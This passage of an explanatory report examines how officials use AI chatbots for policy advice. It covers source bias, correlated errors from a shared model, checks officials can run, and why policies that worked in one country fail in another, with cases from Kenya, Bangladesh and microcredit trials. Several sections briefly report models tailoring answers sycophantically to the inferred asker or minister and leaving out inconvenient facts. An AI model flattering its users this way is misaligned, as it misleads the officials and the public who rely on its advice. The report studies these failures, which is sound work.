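| Civil rights | 0.74 | 0.72 |

Changing the source made a large difference to one argument's score and almost none to the other's. If the model simply treated College Republicans as more credible, both arguments should have scored higher under their name. The source's effect also depended on the argument in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, but GPT-4o showed little sign of this. A mismatch between source and argument is a plausible explanation, but Loi acknowledges that the test didn't isolate it from other differences, such as how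 expert each source seemed.

Coherence bias could distort a chatbot's summary of a public consultation. If an oil company supports a carbon tax, a minister would want to know, because the company has an obvious reason to oppose one. A chatbot with this bias might play down the company's response because it sounds out of character.

Loi thinks models should sometimes consider who made a claim, because readers often can't check it themselves and the source is then useful evidence. But Loi considers it a mistake to merge three separate questions into one score: whether the source really made the claim, how trustworthy the source is, and whether the argument is good.

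Models can also give too much weight to bad evidence. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) found that models identified fabricated statistics 76% to 100% of the time when they examined a study's methods in isolation. But when they combined several sources into one estimate, they gave similar answers whether the statistics were fabricated or valid. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) found that 13 open-weight models preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals and social media, until the researchers repeated the less credible information. A campaign group could exploit this by sending the same claim to a consultation many times.

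Human advisers have similar faults. Loi cites an experiment in which Democrats and Republicans agreed more with harmless sayings when they thought a politician from their own party had said them. *Label Over Logic?* (2026), an experiment with about 500 Americans, found that labels showing who wrote a comment biased people's judgements of its logic more than language models' judgements. A chatbot's source bias is therefore a reason to check its advice, but not necessarily to prefer a human's.

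### When every official asks the same chatbot

Biased advisers do less harm when their biases differ, because their errors partly cancel out. Suppose 20 advisers each forecast a policy's effect with a typical error of 0.15 SD. The typical error of their average is

0.15 × √(r + (1 − r) / 20)

where r is the correlation between any two advisers' errors. If the errors are unrelated, r is 0 and the average has a typical error of only 0.03 SD. If the advisers all consult one chatbot and r rises to 0.9, the error is 0.14 SD, hardly better than asking one of them. A minister would see 20 people in agreement and might reasonably, but wrongly, find this reassuring.

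Marsh warns that such a consensus may reflect only similar prompts and similar answers. The danger is real for forecasts, since GPT-6 Astra gave almost identical ones when Vivalt repeated requests. Switching to another company's model may not help much. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) compared four companies' models on 4,800 statements about social and political topics, and found that the models agreed closely until the researchers told them who wrote each statement. Similar answers could narrow the range of policy options as well as the range of forecasts. *Argument Collapse* (2026), which compares the main arguments of opinion essays on the same question, concludes that language models make public debate less varied.

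Models can disagree sharply on some questions. In 400 foreign-policy scenarios from the *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to use force about 17% of the time when the alternative was not to escalate, while a Llama model did so about 45% of the time. Both models are now old, but the gap shows that a government's choice of supplier can affect the advice it gets. If every department uses the same model, officials may never find out that another would have advised them differently.

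### Which checks would help?

Asking a chatbot the same question in several ways takes little time or effort. Germany's federal guidelines already include this advice, and Marsh supports it. The most useful variations change something that should make no difference. For example, an official writing for a centre-right minister could ask again on behalf of a centre-left one. If the chatbot's assessment of the evidence reverses, the official should not rely on either answer. A consistent assessment rules out one kind of bias but could still be wrong.

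Leaving the minister out of the prompt removes an obvious cue, but the answer may still have a political slant. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found that six models leaned left on all three questionnaires before the researchers varied the asker's identity.

Asking for the opposing case is a good way to recover facts that a sycophantic answer left out. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026) suggests using models to challenge officials' own interpretations and look for bias. But a chatbot can write a fluent case for almost anything, so a persuasive opposing case is weak evidence that the original advice was wrong. The official should look for specific facts to check. It would be better to ask for both cases before revealing which option the minister prefers.

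Tracing every source catches invented references, which have appeared even in reports that governments paid for, and claims that the cited source doesn't support. It doesn't reveal whether the chatbot left out an important study or whether the studies it cites are any good. Pradhan and Goley's results suggest that it helps to ask the model to assess each study's methods separately before it combines the findings.

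Telling a chatbot to disregard who wrote something may not work. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, 2026) found that models still preferred certain sources when prompts explicitly told them not to. Deleting the names is safer. *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias* (UZH News, University of Zurich) recommends asking once with the source and once without, or checking the result with a second model. The first method is the better check for source bias, since two models may share the same bias. An official could then consider separately how far to trust the source, as Loi recommends.

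These checks take time, and the AI-assisted review in the British test saved only about 27 hours. Spending longer than that on checks would make little sense for a routine summary but could be worthwhile for a major tax reform. An official working alone also can't tell that 40 colleagues got the same answer. To find out, a department would have to keep and compare its staff's prompts and the answers they received. For its biggest decisions, it could ask some advisers to write their recommendations before anyone consults a chatbot.

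## Why do policies that worked in one country fail in another?

Much policy advice uses a policy's results in one country (the source country) to suggest that it will have a similar effect in another (the target country). Software makes such results easier to find. *From promise to practice*, a blog post from the International Growth Centre, describes the World Bank's ImpactAI, which summarises evaluations for officials and compares programmes side by side. But even a perfect summary of a well-run trial covers only what happened where the trial took place. How far a finding holds elsewhere is called its external validity.

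### How well does one result predict the next?

In *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?*, Vivalt (2020) measured how much results vary, using 635 evaluations of 20 kinds of development programme, including school meals, bed nets and small loans. According to *Generalisability*, a guide for people who design trials, an official who used one study to predict the result of another on the same kind of programme and outcome would correctly predict whether the effect was positive or negative 61% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The predicted size would typically be wrong by about 249%.

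These figures changed as the research developed. In a talk with the same title, Vivalt (2019) gave 67% for the sign and 215% for the size, and attributed only 9% of the variation to chance in who was sampled. Most of the rest must come from differences between the programmes, the places or the methods of the studies.

Percentage errors exaggerate the problem when effects are small. If a programme raises test scores by 0.02 SD, a prediction of 0.07 SD is wrong by 250%, but few ministries would care. Vivalt used these older studies in 2026 as a benchmark for AI forecasts. Predictions from similar studies had a median error of 0.093 SD and an average error of 0.170 SD, which is still large if a programme must add at least 0.1 SD to be worth its cost.

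The estimates in Vivalt's talk imply that government programmes had effects 0.05 to 0.06 SD smaller than those run by academics or charities. Other recorded characteristics explained little of why results differed, and the most useful one typically reduced the real variation between studies by about 10%. Better records might explain more. Vivalt noted in *What do 600 papers on 20 types of interventions tell us* that too few papers report details such as how much money a cash-grant programme paid.

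Some policies disappoint in a new country because published studies overstated their effects, not because the country is different. The economists Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos compared published studies of nudges, which are small changes such as rewording a letter, with 126 trials by two American "nudge units". The published nudges raised take-up by 8.7 percentage points on average, and the units' nudges raised it by 1.4. According to *Generalisability*, about 70% of the gap came from selective publication, in which studies with striking results are more likely to be published. An adviser who relies only on journals, whether a person or a language model, will overestimate a policy's effect even in the country where it was tested.

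### A weaker study from the right place

Officials may have to choose between a good trial from abroad and a weaker study from home. The trial has no confounding, but the policy's effect may differ between the two countries. The home study covers the right country, but confounding may bias its result. The expected squared errors are

foreign trial: d² + s²

home study: b² + s²

where d is the typical difference between the policy's effects in the two countries, b is the bias from confounding, and s is the study's own chance error. Suppose d is 0.15 SD, b is 0.08 SD and s is 0.05 SD for both studies. The typical error is then 0.16 SD for the foreign trial and 0.09 SD for the home study, so the ministry should prefer the home study even though it is less rigorous.

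*Learning from Experiments When Context Matters* (Pritchett and Sandefur, 2015) compares ordinary studies from the same place with trials from elsewhere, using real estimates for microcredit, migration and education. The ordinary studies had lower mean squared errors. *Context Matters for Size* (Pritchett and Sandefur, 2013) criticises reviews that give most or all of the weight to the most rigorous studies, regardless of where they took place.

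They also argued that effects often vary because of a country's economy and institutions, not the characteristics of the people in the trial. This makes the problem hard to fix with more detailed analysis of the trial data. If a trial finds that tutoring helps poor pupils most, a ministry with more poor pupils can adjust for that. But all the pupils in the trial sit the same exams and have the same education ministry, so researchers can't use the trial to find out how much the exams or the ministry matter.

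This is a good reason to take local evidence seriously, but local evidence isn't always better. Confounding can be severe. In the earlier job subsidy example, the plain comparison was wrong by 12 percentage points, and almost any foreign trial would have been a better guide. Officials usually don't know how large b or d is. And a local study is possible only if some people in the country have already experienced the policy, so a government can't use one to judge a completely new policy.

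### One contract, two employers

Contract teachers in Kenya are a well-known example of a policy that failed to transfer, even within one country. These are extra teachers on short contracts who cost much less than civil servants, and a school can replace them if they teach badly. In an earlier trial in western Kenya, where a charity ran the scheme, pupils taught by contract teachers gained 0.3 standard deviations. In another trial, in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, the gain was about 0.15 standard deviations across whole schools. An adviser with these two results would have had good grounds to recommend the policy.

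In 2009 the Kenyan government announced that it would pay for contract teachers. In *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya*, Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues (2018) tested the scheme in 192 state primary schools across all eight provinces. They randomly assigned the schools to three equal groups: one got no extra teacher, one got a teacher through the Ministry of Education, and one got a teacher through World Vision, an international charity. Both employers used the same contract terms and timetable. Most of the new teachers were offered $67 a month and others $121, while the average civil-service teacher earned $261.

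After 17 months, pupils in the World Vision schools scored 0.18 SD higher than pupils in schools without an extra teacher. In the ministry's schools the gain was 0.02 SD, which is indistinguishable from zero.

The two employers ran the scheme differently. The ministry paid its teachers three months late on average, and World Vision two months late. Turnover was 71% among the ministry's teachers and 45% among World Vision's. The ministry was also hiring 18,000 contract teachers nationwide, which the teachers' union fought with a lawsuit and a national strike. In September 2011 the union won permanent jobs for all 18,000. The teachers in the experiment were not part of this deal, but 38% of those in the ministry's schools believed that the union represented their interests, compared with 15% at World Vision. Teachers who expect a permanent job have less reason to worry about losing a temporary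 one. Contact with the union was associated with gains about 0.29 SD lower in the ministry's schools, but not in World Vision's. This is only a correlation, because union contact was not randomly assigned.

The gap between the two employers also depends on a statistical adjustment. Before the experiment, pupils in the ministry's schools happened to score 0.14 SD higher than pupils in schools without an extra teacher, while World Vision pupils scored 0.04 SD higher. If these initial differences are ignored, the estimated gains are 0.12 SD for the ministry and 0.15 SD for World Vision, a gap of only 0.03 SD. Adjusting for them widens the gap to 0.16 SD, which could still be due to chance, though this is fairly unlikely. Bold and colleagues looked for signs of tampering or faulty data, found nothing worrying and concluded that the initial differences arose by chance. They are probably right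 to adjust for them, but the evidence that the government failed where the charity succeeded is weaker than the headline result suggests.

The ministry got its best results in schools where teachers earned the higher salary, district officials did the hiring, and the school's management committee was trained to supervise the teacher. Scores there rose by 0.53 SD, although the experiment assigned only four schools to this combination. The national programme left out the training and most resembled a version that showed no gain in the ministry's schools. The government could not have learned from the experiment in time, because political pressure had led it to hire the 18,000 teachers only four months after the experiment began.

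### Who controls the food?

In 1980 the Indian state of Tamil Nadu began a programme to weigh young children regularly, give extra food to those who were not growing properly, and advise their mothers on feeding them. *India's Tamil Nadu Nutrition Program* (Heaver, 2002) describes it as one of very few programmes that have reduced malnutrition on a large scale and over a long period. In 1995 Bangladesh began a similar project with World Bank support. The charity Save the Children UK reported in 2003 that child malnutrition was about as common in the project areas as elsewhere, and the World Bank's own evaluators later concluded that the project had done little for children's nutrition overall.

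*Evidence-Based Policy* (2012), by the philosopher Nancy Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie, attributes the failure to the way rural Bangladeshi households divide responsibility for food. The programme assumed that a mother who knew more about nutrition would feed her child better. This was reasonable in Tamil Nadu, where mothers generally decided what their children ate. In rural Bangladesh, men usually did the shopping, and in extended families the husband's mother often controlled how the food was shared out, so the project was advising mothers who could not act on the advice. Some families also gave the child the extra food in place of normal meals, or gave it to someone else.

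Cartwright and Hardie conclude that officials described the programme in the wrong terms. Advising mothers worked in Tamil Nadu because mothers there controlled their children's food. The more general rule was to advise whoever controls the child's food. If Bangladesh had followed that rule, its project would have included sessions for fathers and grandmothers from the start.

The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Heaver credits Tamil Nadu's success to careful analysis before the programme began, strong political commitment and good design at village level, so worse management could also explain the result in Bangladesh. Poor mothers may also lack the money or time to follow advice, whoever decides what the household eats. *Gender, family and the nutritional status of children* used survey data from 1992–93 to examine whether living with a mother-in-law affected young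 children's weight in three Indian states, including Tamil Nadu, and found little variation in nutrition between types of family. That doesn't refute Cartwright and Hardie, who were explaining why advice to mothers failed in Bangladesh, not why children in India were underweight. But comparing two places that differ in household customs, management and poverty can't show which of these caused the different results. A better test would have been to invite grandmothers and fathers to the sessions in half the Bangladeshi villages, chosen at random.

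### What has to travel with a policy

Cartwright calls the conditions that a policy needs in order to work its *support factors*. A match lights only if there is oxygen and the wood is dry, and a feeding programme for mothers works only if they control the food. The average effect of a policy that needs one support factor is

average effect = effect where the factor is present × share of cases where it is present

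If advice improves a child's nutrition by 0.3 standard deviations (SD) when the mother controls the food and has no effect otherwise, the average effect is 0.27 SD where 90% of mothers control the food and 0.06 SD where 20% do. Trials in the two places could therefore find different effects even if both were flawless.

Support factors are also often easy to miss in a randomised trial. Drawing lots means that mothers control the food about equally often in both groups, and nothing in the headline result would prompt anyone to ask about it. To find such factors, someone has to work out, step by step, how the policy produces its effect and what each step requires. Cartwright also uses the example of class sizes. A large trial in Tennessee in the 1980s found that pupils learned more in smaller classes. California then cut class sizes across the state in 1996, but it had too few qualified teachers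 and spare classrooms, and the results were disappointing.

The political scientists David Dolowitz and David Marsh approached the same problem from the side of the government that does the borrowing. In an article published in 2000, they distinguished three ways in which policy transfer goes wrong:

- **Uninformed transfer:** the borrowing government knows too little about how the policy works in the source country.
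- **Incomplete transfer:** it leaves out something that made the policy succeed, as Kenya's national programme may have done by dropping the training for school committees.
- **Inappropriate transfer:** it copies the policy accurately but ignores differences in society, politics or the economy, which is Cartwright and Hardie's diagnosis of Bangladesh.

These causes of failure overlap a good deal, because a government that doesn't know why a policy worked abroad is also likely to leave out something important. They are easier to identify after a failure than before one, when any difference between the two countries might matter. They have different remedies, though. More research can help a government understand the policy, and a bigger budget may pay for a missing component, but neither will help if the policy doesn't suit the country.

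Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock, who study why governments struggle to carry out reforms, think some copied policies were never likely to work. Governments can win loans and praise by adopting institutions that look like those of successful countries, whether or not the copies do the same job. They call this *isomorphic mimicry*, a term from biology, where a harmless snake may gain protection by looking like a venomous one. Uganda's anti-corruption laws once scored 99 out of 100 in an international rating, yet corruption remained widespread. A law needs investigators, judges and officials who are willing to enforce it against powerful people, and a government can't get them by copying another country's law or by having a chatbot draft a good one in minutes.

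The Kenyan contracts had a similar problem. Both employers used the same wording, but a threat not to renew a contract affects how people teach only if they believe it. Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock advise governments to start from a local problem, try small changes and adjust them as they learn, instead of importing a finished solution. This takes longer and would waste time on something like a vaccine, which works much the same way everywhere. It makes more sense for policies that depend heavily on how thousands of officials behave.

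### The places that go first

Trials can mislead even when a policy needs no unusual support factors, because the places that host them are rarely typical. Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, tested this with 111 randomised trials run by the American company Opower, covering 8.6 million households. To encourage households to save energy, Opower sent them letters comparing their electricity use with their neighbours'. Allcott used detailed data from the first ten sites to predict the savings at the next 101, and substantially overestimated them.

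One reason was that electricity companies in more environmentalist areas were more likely to adopt the programme, and their customers responded more strongly to the letters. Another was that companies began with households that used a lot of electricity and had more to cut, so the savings fell as the programme expanded to everyone else. Allcott had data on 512,000 households at the first ten sites, but adjusting for many of their recorded characteristics did not remove the bias because it is very hard to measure every characteristic that matters, as a World Bank blog post on the research points out.

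Suppose a policy would cut electricity use by 3% in 20 keen towns and by 1% in 80 others. If all the early trials take place in keen towns, they will suggest a saving of 3%, but the average saving across all 100 towns would be (20 × 3 + 80 × 1) / 100 = 1.4%. More trials in keen towns would only make the 3% estimate more precise. An AI system that treated ten consistent trials as stronger evidence than two would become more confident in an estimate that is too high for the 100 towns as a whole.

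Countries that host policy trials probably differ from those that don't. A trial of a school programme needs a ministry that will let researchers assign it at random, and often a charity that can deliver it well. Countries with neither will be missing from the evidence, though they may need advice most. Tr ​ial results may therefore overstate how well a policy would work elsewhere, but they could understate it if researchers tested the policy first in the hardest places.

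### A programme that travelled

Some policies do work in very different places. BRAC, a large Bangladeshi charity, developed what is now called the graduation programme in 2002 to help the poorest families earn a living. The programme gives families something productive, usually livestock, and teaches them to look after it. For a while they also get food or cash, so that they don't have to eat or sell the animals. Staff visit regularly for up to two years, encourage saving and give advice on health.

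Abhijit Banerjee, Esther Duflo and colleagues reported in 2015 on randomised trials of this programme in Ethiopia, Ghana, Honduras, India, Pakistan and Peru, with 10,495 participants. A year after all support had ended, families who had taken part still consumed an average of 0.12 standard deviations more than families who hadn't, and they owned more. The researchers estimated that the benefits exceeded the costs in every country except Honduras, where most families had received chickens and many of the birds died of disease.

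The programme probably worked in different countries because it supplied most of its own support factors. A goat is of little use to a family that doesn't know how to treat a sick animal or can't feed itself until the goat has kids, and the programme dealt with both problems. Later research in Ghana supports this explanation. Families who received only the animals did not get similar benefits, so a government that copied just the cheapest part of the programme would have made an incomplete transfer. Local organisations could also change details such as which animals to provide and whether to give food or cash, and the case of the Honduran chickens shows that these choices matter.

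Simpler programmes can work in other countries too. In Vivalt's 2019 figures, one study predicted the sign of another at least 90% of the time for only a few combinations of programme and outcome, including bed nets and malaria, and cash grants tied to school enrolment. Predictions were little better than a coin toss for lessons in managing money and for microcredit, which researchers have tested in seven well-known trials. This makes sense because a bed net works as long as someone sleeps under it, and a grant that depends on enrolment pays families directly for the outcome the ministry wants. A loan raises income only if the borrower has a good business idea, customers with money to spend and enough luck to repay.

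Six successful trials still left two doubts about the graduation programme. Charities and similar organisations had delivered it, as World Vision did in Kenya, and the places weren't a random sample of poor countries, since each had an organisation able and willing to take part. A trial in Niger, published in *Nature* in 2022, partly addressed the first doubt. It added parts of the programme to a government-run cash-transfer scheme, and families' consumption rose there as well.

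## Can an AI system work out whether a foreign policy will work locally?

A policy's average effect can differ between two countries just because their populations differ. A spreadsheet can correct for that if someone supplies the right numbers. It is much harder to predict how a country's institutions and economy will change the policy's effect.

### Reweighting the result

The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, set out the conditions under which a trial's result applies to a different population. Their simplest example is a trial in Los Angeles whose result someone wants to use in New York, where people are older on average. The solution is to take the effect in each age group in Los Angeles and average these effects according to the size of each group in New York. For a policy, this *transport formula* is

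effect in target country = sum over all groups of (effect in the group in the source country × the group's share of the target country's population)

Suppose a training programme raises scores on a skills test by 8 points in towns and 2 points in villages. The source country is 75% urban, so the average gain there is 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 2 = 6.5 points. The target country is only 25% urban, so the same calculation gives 0.25 × 8 + 0.75 × 2 = 3.5 points. If the programme must add 5 points to be worth its cost, it is a good choice only for the source country. An adviser who looked only at the 6.5-point average would recommend it to both.

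Demographers have averaged in this way for about a century. Pearl and Bareinboim worked out when the answer is right. The main condition is that the effect within each group is the same in both countries, so villages in the target country must respond to the programme as those in the source country did.

This can easily be false. Suppose the programme teaches people on computers and did badly in the source country's villages because they had no reliable electricity. If villages in the target country have reliable electricity, the programme will add 8 points there too, and the formula's 3.5 is far too low.

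Pearl and Bareinboim give a similar example in which language skills are used as a proxy for age. If New Yorkers are the same age as people in Los Angeles but learn the language earlier, the Los Angeles result applies to New York without adjustment. If New Yorkers are older, the result may need adjusting. When nobody has recorded people's ages, the data can look identical in both cases, so an analyst has to know why the two cities differ, and more computing power would not help.

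The formula also fails if the policy moves people between groups. If the training led many villagers to find jobs in towns, for example, the urban share from before the programme would be the wrong weight.

Pearl and Bareinboim's theory covers much more complicated cases. It can show whether any correct formula exists, given a diagram of what causes what and where the two places differ. But an official who learns that none exists still has no estimate. Felekis, Giampouras and colleagues (2026), in *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions*, propose calculating a range for such cases, even with no data from the target. They tested this on simulated data and one ecological dataset. The user must first decide how different the two places could be, and for a national policy that would be largely guesswork.

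### Does reweighting work in practice?

Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, tested the adjustment on 680 studies at 65 sites, where different laboratories had repeated the same psychology experiments. They used the result at one site to predict the result at another, adjusting for characteristics such as age, gender, education, income and political views. Each prediction came with a range that should have contained the actual result 95% of the time.

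The ranges contained the actual result less often than that. In some cases they did worse than ranges with no adjustment, because they understated the remaining uncertainty. The adjustment also did not reliably bring the predictions closer to the results. Jin and colleagues also cite research on welfare-to-work experiments in which differences in participants' recorded characteristics explained less than 10% of the variation between sites. A ministry that adjusts for its urban share may therefore solve only a small part of the problem.

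Sites that differed more in their recorded characteristics also tended to differ more in unrecorded ways, so a ministry could allow for a wider range of possible results when using a trial from a very different country. Jin and colleagues caution that this pattern may hold only where everyone tries to run the same experiment in the same way. A national programme with different staff and a smaller budget is a much bigger change from the original trial, so even the wider range could be too narrow.

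### When the country itself changes the effect

A single trial can't show how much a country's institutions matter, but comparing trials from different countries might. Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong (2026), in *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity*, developed a method for calculating what trials in several countries can and can't establish about another country.

Their smallest example has two source sites and two factors. Suppose, for instance, that a school programme's effect depends on how well a country pays its teachers and how closely it supervises them, each measured on a scale that starts at 0. Each extra unit of pay or supervision changes the effect by a fixed amount.

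| Country | Pay | Supervision | Effect of the programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| First source country | 0 | 0 | 3 points |
| Second source country | 1 | 1 | 4.2 points |
| Target country A | 2 | 2 | 5.4 points |
| Target country B | 1 | 0 | Unknown |

The two trials show that a unit of pay and a unit of supervision together add 1.2 points. Country A has two units of each, so the effect there must be 3 + 2 × 1.2 = 5.4 points. Country B has the extra pay without the extra supervision, and the trials can't separate the effects of the two. Pay might account for all of the 1.2 points or none of them, or it might even add 5 points while supervision takes away 3.8. The trials therefore give no estimate for country B, even though it looks more like the source countries than country A does.

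The analyst can narrow the possibilities by assuming a limit on how much each factor matters. If a unit of either factor can change the effect by at most 1 point, supervision can account for at most 1 of the 1.2 points, so pay must account for at least 0.2. The effect in country B is then between 3.2 and 4 points. If the programme has to add 3.4 points to be worth its cost, the ministry still doesn't know whether to adopt it. With a limit of 0.7 instead of 1, the range would be 3.5 to 3.7 and the programme would be worth its cost. The trials are the same in both cases, so the recommendation depends on the analyst's choice of limit.

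### Six countries and nine unknowns

Boyarsky and colleagues applied the method to the seven randomised trials of microcredit, which offers small loans to poor households. *Understanding the Impact of Microcredit Expansions* (Meager, 2015), an earlier analysis of the same trials, found that access to loans probably raised household business profits by about $7 a fortnight, from an average of $95 without them, but could not rule out a negative effect. Nearly all the variation between countries came from the 27% of households that already ran a business. The benefits also tended to be smaller where interest rates were higher and loans were larger, but seven countries are too few to show that either was the cause.

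Boyarsky and colleagues predicted the effect of microcredit on household revenue in each of seven countries from the results in the other six. They described lending in each country by its interest rate, the size of loans relative to income, and how the lender promoted them. They also included the square of each characteristic and the product of each pair, making nine terms in all, because a very high interest rate might do disproportionate harm and large loans might matter more when they are also expensive.

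Six countries provide only five independent comparisons, one between the first country and each of the others. Each gives one equation, and five equations can't determine nine unknowns, so at least four independent combinations of the nine remain undetermined. Larger trials would not solve this. A trial with a million households would measure the effect in its own country almost perfectly, but it would not show what would happen there under different lending terms.

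The researchers therefore added three assumptions:

- A typical difference between countries in any one term changes revenue by at most one SD.
- Higher interest rates don't make access to loans more beneficial.
- No square or product matters more than any of the three basic characteristics.

They then compared the predictions with the results of the trials they had set aside, in units of household revenue.

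| | Bosnia | Morocco |
|---|---|---|
| Effect found in the country's own trial | 79.8 | 80.9 |
| Width of the predicted range with the first two assumptions | 4,390 | about 6,490 |
| Predicted range with all three assumptions | 37.1 to 127.3 | −1,653.1 to 4,763.4 |

The effects in Bosnia and Morocco were almost identical, but the other trials were much more informative about Bosnia. Morocco's lending terms differed from those in the source countries mostly in ways on which the six trials provided no evidence. The range for Morocco is too wide to support any decision, but it would at least have shown an official there that the foreign trials had not settled the question.

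The prediction for Bosnia is more fragile than it looks. It depends heavily on the third assumption, which narrowed the range by 98%. That assumption is strong because it uses the effect of interest rates to limit the combined effect of promotion and loan size, neither of which is related to interest rates. When Boyarsky and colleagues compared each product only with the two characteristics that make it up, they could no longer tell whether the effect was positive. The same happened when they left out any one of the six source countries.

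Allowing for chance error weakens the prediction further by widening the Bosnian range to between −1,069.6 and 1,407.0. The calculation also involves dividing the data into parts. The researchers tried seven divisions, and in four of them no solution fitted both the data and the assumptions.

The method also leaves out the possibility that interest rates affect existing business owners differently from other households. This is a serious omission for microcredit, since most of the variation that Meager found came from business owners.

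Meager used a simpler approach that works without a theory of interest rates. It treats a new country as part of the same group as the seven and predicts the effect there from the average and spread of their effects. But this is suitable only if the official has no particular reason to expect a larger or smaller effect than elsewhere, and only for places that could plausibly have hosted such a trial.

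### What a language model could add

All these methods require someone to decide which factors matter, and a language model could help with that. It can read far more than an official has time for, including audit reports, anthropologists' accounts of village life and the local press. These sources might suggest that a feeding programme depends on who controls the household's food, as it may have done in Bangladesh, or that contract teachers will leave if the ministry pays them late. A model could also compare how the source and target countries hire teachers or collect taxes.

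Within seconds, a model can list 40 factors that could affect a programme, but each one adds another unknown, and there may be data from only six countries. The official needs a short list that explains why each factor would change the programme's effect.

Written sources can also be misleading, because laws and official guides describe how institutions are supposed to work. A model that relied on Uganda's highly rated anti-corruption laws would overestimate how well the country controls corruption. There may be no written record that a district office has had no working vehicle for a year, though its staff could explain in a short phone call how that would affect a programme of home visits.

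### Do models know some countries better than others?

*PolicyLLM* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares how well models understand policy in China and the United States. Its test, PolicyBench, has about 21,000 questions based on documents from China's State Council and American federal departments. Some questions are about facts such as dates. Others are about a policy's aims, the people it affects and the institutions behind it, or require the model to apply a policy to a case. In one question, the model must work out how much a local government has to pay towards a cost increase on a disaster-relief project when the federal government covers 80%.

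These are the average scores of the 11 models they tested:

| Type of question | Chinese policy | US policy |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | 51% | 54% |
| Understanding aims, interests and institutions | 58% | 63% |
| Applying a policy | 74% | 70% |
| Overall | 61.0% | 62.4% |

The overall gap between Chinese and American policy is tiny, but there are larger gaps in opposite directions for applying policy and understanding it. Ten of the 11 models did better on Chinese policy when they had to apply it. The five-point deficit in understanding Chinese policy is more relevant to transferring a policy, because that depends on how institutions work and whose interests they serve. Bao and colleagues asked about Chinese policy in Chinese and American policy in English, so the deficit could reflect the language, the country or harder questions.

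The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now old, and current ones would probably score higher. Four experts who could consult the policy documents correctly answered 88% of a smaller sample of the understanding questions. This suggests that an official should give a model the relevant laws and guidance instead of relying on what it learned in training.

China is also an easy test of whether models neglect some countries, because so much has been written about it. *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, on Nigeria, which is less well documented. The models answered the same 100 questions about each of Nigeria, Britain and the United States, mostly on population and health statistics such as fertility rates. In English, the eight models averaged 49% to 50% on Britain and the United States but 20% on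 Nigeria. The three strongest models scored 66% to 79% on the two richer countries, and none scored above 31% on Nigeria in any language.

Afolabi and colleagues also asked every question in Nigerian Pidgin, Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá. On average, the models scored 9 points lower in Yorùbá than in English on questions about Nigeria, and 22 to 24 points lower on questions about Britain and the United States. The drop was smaller for Nigeria because the models had little knowledge of it even in English. Letting them answer in English made almost no difference. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 kept nearly all their knowledge of Britain and America in the Nigerian languages, while some weaker models lost about two-thirds of it. An official who works in Yorùbá and wants to learn from a British programme therefore has more reason than most to choose a strong model.

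The gap extends beyond Nigeria. Across all 54 African countries, Claude Opus 5 correctly answered 98% of questions on politics and 96% on culture, but only 26% on statistics. An official who tested the model by asking about the country's president and constitution would get excellent answers, and might then trust it on the birth rate. *ListQA* (2026), a test that asks for lists of facts from Wikipedia, also found that models did worst on Africa and Asia, regardless of their size or maker. These regions barely affected the overall scores because 78% of the questions concerned North America.

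The transport formula uses statistics as weights, so missing statistics are a particular problem for it. In the training example, the programme is worth its cost only if more than half the population lives in towns. If a model recalled the urban share as 55% when it was 25%, it would calculate a gain of 5.3 points and recommend the programme, but the true gain would be 3.5.

This is probably the easiest weakness to fix. The figures are public, and Afolabi and colleagues think that models fail to learn them because they appear in tables in PDF reports rather than in ordinary prose. They recommend having models look them up in official tables. Their test measured what models remembered, so a model that can search the web or read an attached census report should do much better. The evidence is also narrower than it looks, since 81 of the 100 Nigerian answers came from one survey. Looking up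 a figure helps only if the government has collected it recently and accurately, which poorer countries are less likely to have done.

### What an official could do

An official considering a policy from another country could begin by listing the factors that would change its effect. A language model, the people who ran the original programme and the staff who would run the local one can all suggest factors. Someone should be able to explain how each factor would make the policy work better or worse. In the training example, the list might include electricity, the number of qualified instructors and how far people live from a class. It is best to settle the list before seeing any results, as with the weights in an objective.

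The next task is to check these factors locally. The urban share should come from the national statistics office. To find out whether villages have reliable electricity, it is better to visit or phone a random sample of them, because official records may count a village as connected even if the power is off most of the day. The official could ask a model where to look for each fact, but should not use its memory as the source.

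The official can then calculate a range for the average gain. Suppose these checks suggest that the programme would add 6 to 9 points in towns, but 1 to 6 in villages, where the power supply is patchy. With 25% of people in towns, the average gain would be between 0.25 × 6 + 0.75 × 1 = 2.25 points and 0.25 × 9 + 0.75 × 6 = 6.75 points. The programme needs to add 5 points, so it could succeed or fail.

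Boyarsky and colleagues recommend adding assumptions one at a time and reporting how each changes the range. They also suggest leaving out each source country in turn to check whether the conclusion still holds. A minister could then see, for example, that the case for the programme depends entirely on one optimistic assumption about villages. An AI system could run all these variations in minutes, so it is hard to justify giving the minister a single number.

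The range for the training programme includes failure, so the ministry should run a local pilot in villages. If towns gain 8 points, the programme is worthwhile overall only if villages gain at least 4, because 0.25 × 8 + 0.75 × 4 = 5. Changing the gain in towns to 6 or 9 points moves that threshold only to about 4.7 or 3.7, so the result depends mainly on the gain in villages.

The ministry should choose the pilot villages at random and have its ordinary staff, not a charity, run the classes. Meanwhile, if the programme costs about the same per person everywhere, the ministry could start it in the towns, where even the lowest estimate is above 5 points.

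## Do officials catch bad recommendations?

Most safeguards on AI advice depend on a person to recognize and reject bad recommendations. More officials are now in this position. In a survey of 2,060 US federal policymakers and senior staff, 27% said AI informs their view of a topic, up from 17% in 2025 (Axios, *AI use surges among policymakers*, 2026).

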